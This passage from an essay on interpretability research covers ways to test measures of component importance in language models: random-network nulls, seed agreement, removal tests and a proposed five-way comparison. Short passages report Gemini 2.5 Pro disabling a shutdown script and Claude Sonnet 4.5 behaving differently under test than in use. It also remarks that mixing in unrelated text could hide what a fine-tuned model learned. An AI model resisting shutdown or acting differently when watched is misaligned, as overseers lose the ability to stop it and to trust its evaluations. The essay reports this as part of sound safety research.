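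Both sides can cite this result as support. Nobody told the agent what subject to look for, which is what the ambitious side wants from a method, and the method worked on a concrete task. It also didn't need a general measure of importance. With the original model as a reference point, it only had to find which directions had changed, which is easier than finding which ones matter.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting caused by every fine-tuning document sharing a subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers, the agents failed, though some models also learned the false facts less well. The mechanism remains unclear, and the grading relied on other language models. The researchers mainly warn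 that narrowly fine-tuned models may be too easy to read to serve as realistic tests. These results also imply that a developer could probably hide what a model had learned by mixing in unrelated text.

### Measuring effects in the world

The pragmatists still expect studying a model's internals to help with some tasks. The commenter on *Renormalization Redux* went further and doubted that anyone would need elaborate interpretability once researchers could measure a network's effects in the world.

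Good evidence supports part of the claim. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model had been told to solve a series of math problems, but also that it would be shut down before finishing them. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

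Looking inside a network also can't replace studying its effects. To find out whether a chatbot that praises every idea harms young users, researchers have to study those users, perhaps for years, and scoring neurons won't help with that.

The claim fails when people need to foresee harm. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no harmful behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million conversations would include about 3,000 harmful ones. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no harmful behaviour, and even one case may be too many if the harm is irreversible.

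That calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't, and more tests of the same kind would still have given a rate of zero. The researchers had to change something inside the model to find out the measurement was wrong.

Even then, they had to judge the result by the model's behaviour, so subtracting the direction might have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. This could happen if the direction overlapped with concepts related to misbehaviour. Nanda's team doubts this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but says researchers who use the method have to check.

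## How an importance measure can be tested

Importance measures are hard to test because no component of a large language model has an agreed importance to check them against. A thermometer maker, by contrast, can check a new design in melting ice, whose temperature is known. Nanda's team also lacked a known value when they subtracted a direction and saw misaligned behaviour 8% of the time. Nobody knew the true rate, so they had to ask whether the subtraction had revealed the behaviour or caused it.

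Researchers therefore tend to check a measure against a standard similar to the one they used to build it. Suppose they rank components by effect on the next-token distribution, delete the lowest-ranked ones and find that the loss barely rises. This shows that the ranking does what they designed it to do. A ranking would pass the same check even if it kept component C, which only starts harmless tangents, and discarded component D, which helps to get the answer right. Checking an outcome measure by the rate of right answers is circular in the same way.

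*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts this choice into a formula. A researcher picks a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations, and a way $d$ to compare answers. The best explanation $e$ is the permitted one with the smallest average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[\,d\big(f(q),\,e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $f(q)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives. Once someone has fixed the three choices, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. But nothing stops a researcher from making choices that favour a preferred explanation, and the paper asks only that they report them.

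### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test an importance measure against a known answer by building a network around a mechanism they chose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied small networks of this kind, which learn to imitate a larger, sparsely connected network but have to pass everything through a narrow layer. Researchers can use the larger network to tell which connections belong to the intended circuit and which are side effects of the narrow layer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* extended this work to a trained transformer and found that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit. This supports scoring weights by helpfulness, but training had used the same loss to build the circuit, so the measure and the known answer were not independent.

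Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted features in artificial activations instead. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and the correct number active at a time. When every planted feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 99.9%.

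Real features differ greatly in how often they occur, so Korznikov and colleagues also tried frequencies from about 6% of activations down to 3 in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the best type recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. A type could recover few features and still explain most of the variance because the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activity. An importance measure that averages over inputs also favours common components.

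Planted features are simpler than the features a language model learns, because they occur independently and point in random directions. A more basic limitation is that the answer key lists the planted features without ranking them by importance. If a researcher plants two mechanisms that do different things, a good detection method should find both, but which one matters more depends on the purpose of the explanation.

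### Random networks and random features

A method meant to find what a network has learned should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. They then tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the tokens on which each feature was active.

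In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They failed only in a control that gave every token fresh random numbers each time it appeared, which removed all information about the text. One possible reason is that random weights preserve structure already in the text. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same few entries active.

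Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained networks from the random ones with a simple measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, while most features in the random models continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its directions at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The partly random ones scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, for making targeted changes to the model's answers.

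One of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because each direction can move as long as its cosine with its starting value stays at or above 0.8. This leaves plenty of room to learn, since a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even so, the scores are a reason not to treat any of these tests as proof that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

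The score an importance measure should give on a random network depends on how it defines importance. Removing part of a random network changes its predictions, so next-token scores will be above zero. These scores are correct on the next-token view, because the part does affect the output, but a researcher would be wrong to treat them as evidence that the network has learned something. Outcome scores should be near zero, because a random network answers at chance level and should still do so with any part removed.

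### Agreement between training runs

If an importance ranking changes when someone repeats the analysis from a different random starting point (a seed), the ranking can't describe the network alone. Delisle and Tan used this test to show that massive activations had distorted their feature rankings. Poor agreement between runs is common even without this distortion. They cite an earlier study of Llama-3-8B in which only 30% of autoencoder features recurred in a second run.

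Good agreement between runs is weaker evidence than poor agreement. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of feature activations in GPT-2, the share of the 50 highest-ranked features that recurred across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Agreement rose because the penalty makes every run split the dominant direction in a similar way. But features that point partly along that direction still filled 73% of the top 50, down from 93.6%, so the ranking still depended on the direction that had caused the problem.

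Two runs can find the same information even when their results agree poorly. Delisle and Tan mention work in which individual features often failed to recur, but the spaces they spanned mostly did. In such cases, scoring a group of features together may be safer than ranking its members.

All of these comparisons keep the language model fixed. Retraining it from a new seed would be a stricter test, but neuron 12 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another. Researchers would first have to match components by what they do, and a poor match could make a reliable measure look unreliable.

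### Testing against chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis falsely detected activity related to the people's emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should also test their explanations of neural networks against chance, using randomised networks as the null hypothesis.

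The test runs the same method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $T$ is the result for the trained network and $T_b$ the result for copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, for example, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Training did make a difference for probes that predicted the location of named places from Pythia-160M's activations. The model's token embeddings already held much of the information ($R^2$ of about 0.45), and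 random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the final layer. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than 0.38.

Testing many components separately requires many more randomised networks. To test 10,000 components with a 5% chance of any false finding, a researcher needs p-values below 0.000005 under the usual correction. Since $\hat p$ can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, that would take about 200,000 randomised networks. It is more practical to record the highest score any component reaches in each randomised network, and to compare the trained network's components with those maxima. A hundred randomised networks are then enough for a p-value of 0.01, though only components that score above almost every component in those networks will pass.

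Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a baseline for a circuit's connections that requires less computation. They added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of its connections. Removing a connection that belongs to the circuit should have a larger effect than most such removals. They also tested whether the circuit performed as well as the whole model, and whether the rest of the model had lost all information about the task.

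Two circuits that programmers had written directly into a network's weights passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well the circuit matched the model. Passing doesn't prove that a circuit has no faults, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't reveal one, which is more likely with a small sample.

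More data can't decide between two explanations if they predict the same results on every test being run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is set to 1. Only the circuit with both units passes both tests. An importance measure that relies on removal alone misses this, so a fair test should also set components to values from other inputs.

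### Removing what scores low

If a measure is good, deleting the components it ranks lowest should do less damage than deleting the same number at random. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues tested methods that estimate which pixels an image classifier relies on. They blanked out the pixels each method ranked highest, retrained the classifier on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Xu's experiment on the unembedding showed a similar problem in language models, where deleting the directions with the smallest singular values did more harm than deleting random ones.

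A network that has never seen blanked-out images may fail on them simply because they look strange, so Hooker and colleagues retrained the classifier. Retraining is less suitable for testing a network's components, because it produces a different network, which may learn to do without a component that the original relied on. Replacing a component's activations with their averages is a better way to limit the strangeness, although it doesn't remove it.

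A removal test for a language model should use different inputs from those that produced the ranking, preferably with a different mix of subjects. If the same data is split at random, both halves will probably lack the same rare cases. The test should also have the model write whole texts after parts are removed. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports pruning results on existing text, where the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

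Long rollouts are practical for testing a ranking, though not for scoring every component. The researcher deletes all the low-ranked components together, so each ranking needs only one altered model. Comparing five rankings with five random deletions and the intact model takes 8,800 rollouts, at 800 for each of the 11 models. Scoring 10,000 components one by one would take 8 million. Deleting the low-ranked components together also exposes pairs that back each other up, which look unimportant when each is deleted alone.

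### Scoring the same components five ways

These tests can expose a bad measure, but they don't show where the five views disagree. For that, researchers need to score the same components of the same model under every view. A small model is enough, if it can solve simple timetable problems and has 100 to 200 attention heads and blocks of neurons to score. Its training texts should contain tangents that begin half the time and have no effect on the answer. The experiment could then run as follows:

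1. Replace each component's output with its average, and use the same replacement for all five scores where possible.
2. For the next-token view, add up the KL divergence over the model's own rollouts.
3. For the outcome view, measure the change in the rate of right answers.
4. For the internal view, measure how far the activations of later layers move, relative to their normal variation.
5. For the training view, estimate each component's local learning coefficient on the training loss, and record the rise in that loss when the component is removed.
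6. For the scale view, intervene only while the model writes its answer. Then restore the component, ask a fixed follow-up question and compare the replies.

The follow-up question solves a problem with measuring persistence by counting tokens. Removing a 40-token tangent shifts everything after it 40 tokens earlier, so the two texts would look different at any given position even if they had the same content. Replies to the same question start from the same point, so a researcher can compare them by training a classifier to guess whether a reply came from an altered run. If the classifier is right a fraction $a$ of the time on new replies, with equal numbers of each kind, the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies is at least $2a-1$, apart from sampling error.

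Noise could make two measures seem to disagree when they don't. Each score should therefore come from two separate halves of the data, and the correlation between the halves gives its reliability. If the true correlation between two measures is $r$, the observed one will be roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r\,\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2},$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are their reliabilities. Suppose the next-token score has a reliability of 0.9 and the outcome score, which depends on sampled answers, only 0.4. Two measures in perfect agreement would then show a correlation of just 0.6.

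The last step is to delete the lowest-ranked half of the components under each view and test every reduced model by all five standards. Success by its own standard alone is little evidence for a ranking, but a ranking that also does well by the other standards would be useful to people who disagree about what matters.

### What each view predicts for tangents

The clearest disagreements should involve components that are active only around tangents. Some, like component C, start the tangent. Others act only while the model is writing it, for example by supplying the date when British railways adopted standard time.

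| Component | Next-token effect | Outcome | Use by later layers | Training | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts harmless tangents | High | Near zero | High | High | Near zero |
| Supplies facts during tangents | High inside them, lower on average | Near zero | High inside them | Rises with the number of such tangents in the training text | Low, unless the follow-up concerns those facts |
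| Carries the hour in the sum | High where a carry occurs | High | High where a carry occurs | Rises with the number of carries in the training text | High if the reply uses the answer |
| Sets British spelling | High at affected words | Zero | High at affected words | Rises with the number of affected words | High |

The persistence column is the least certain, because the model can still attend to the tangent when it answers the follow-up question. If a harmless tangent often changes the replies, its effect doesn't fade, contrary to the scale view.

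A second version of the model would help distinguish the measures. Its training texts would contain the same tangents, equally often, but the answer after a tangent would be right only 40% of the time instead of 90%. Removing component C would then raise the rate of right answers by about 24 percentage points, but would have the same effect as before on the token where a tangent begins. On the outcome view, C should move from the bottom of the ranking to near the top, while on the next-token view its score should hardly change. Persistence should rise along with the outcome score, because a wrong arrival time carries over into the reply.

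If the five rankings were nearly the same apart from noise, the choice between views would make little practical difference for such a model. If persistence tracked the outcome much better than next-token effect did, researchers could use persistence when they don't know which outcomes to record.

### Comparisons so far

Several studies have each compared two of these measures. Ji et al. and Baker et al. both compared training-based scores with the damage from removal, and the agreement ranged from fairly good to almost none. Rofin et al. compared effects on the next token with effects on later tokens. The virtual-weight study compared effectiveness with helpfulness.

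None of these studies scored the same components in all five ways. The biggest gap is in scoring by outcome. Researchers have mostly scored tokens and sentences this way, or removed attention heads in large groups, so they have no ranking of single components to compare.
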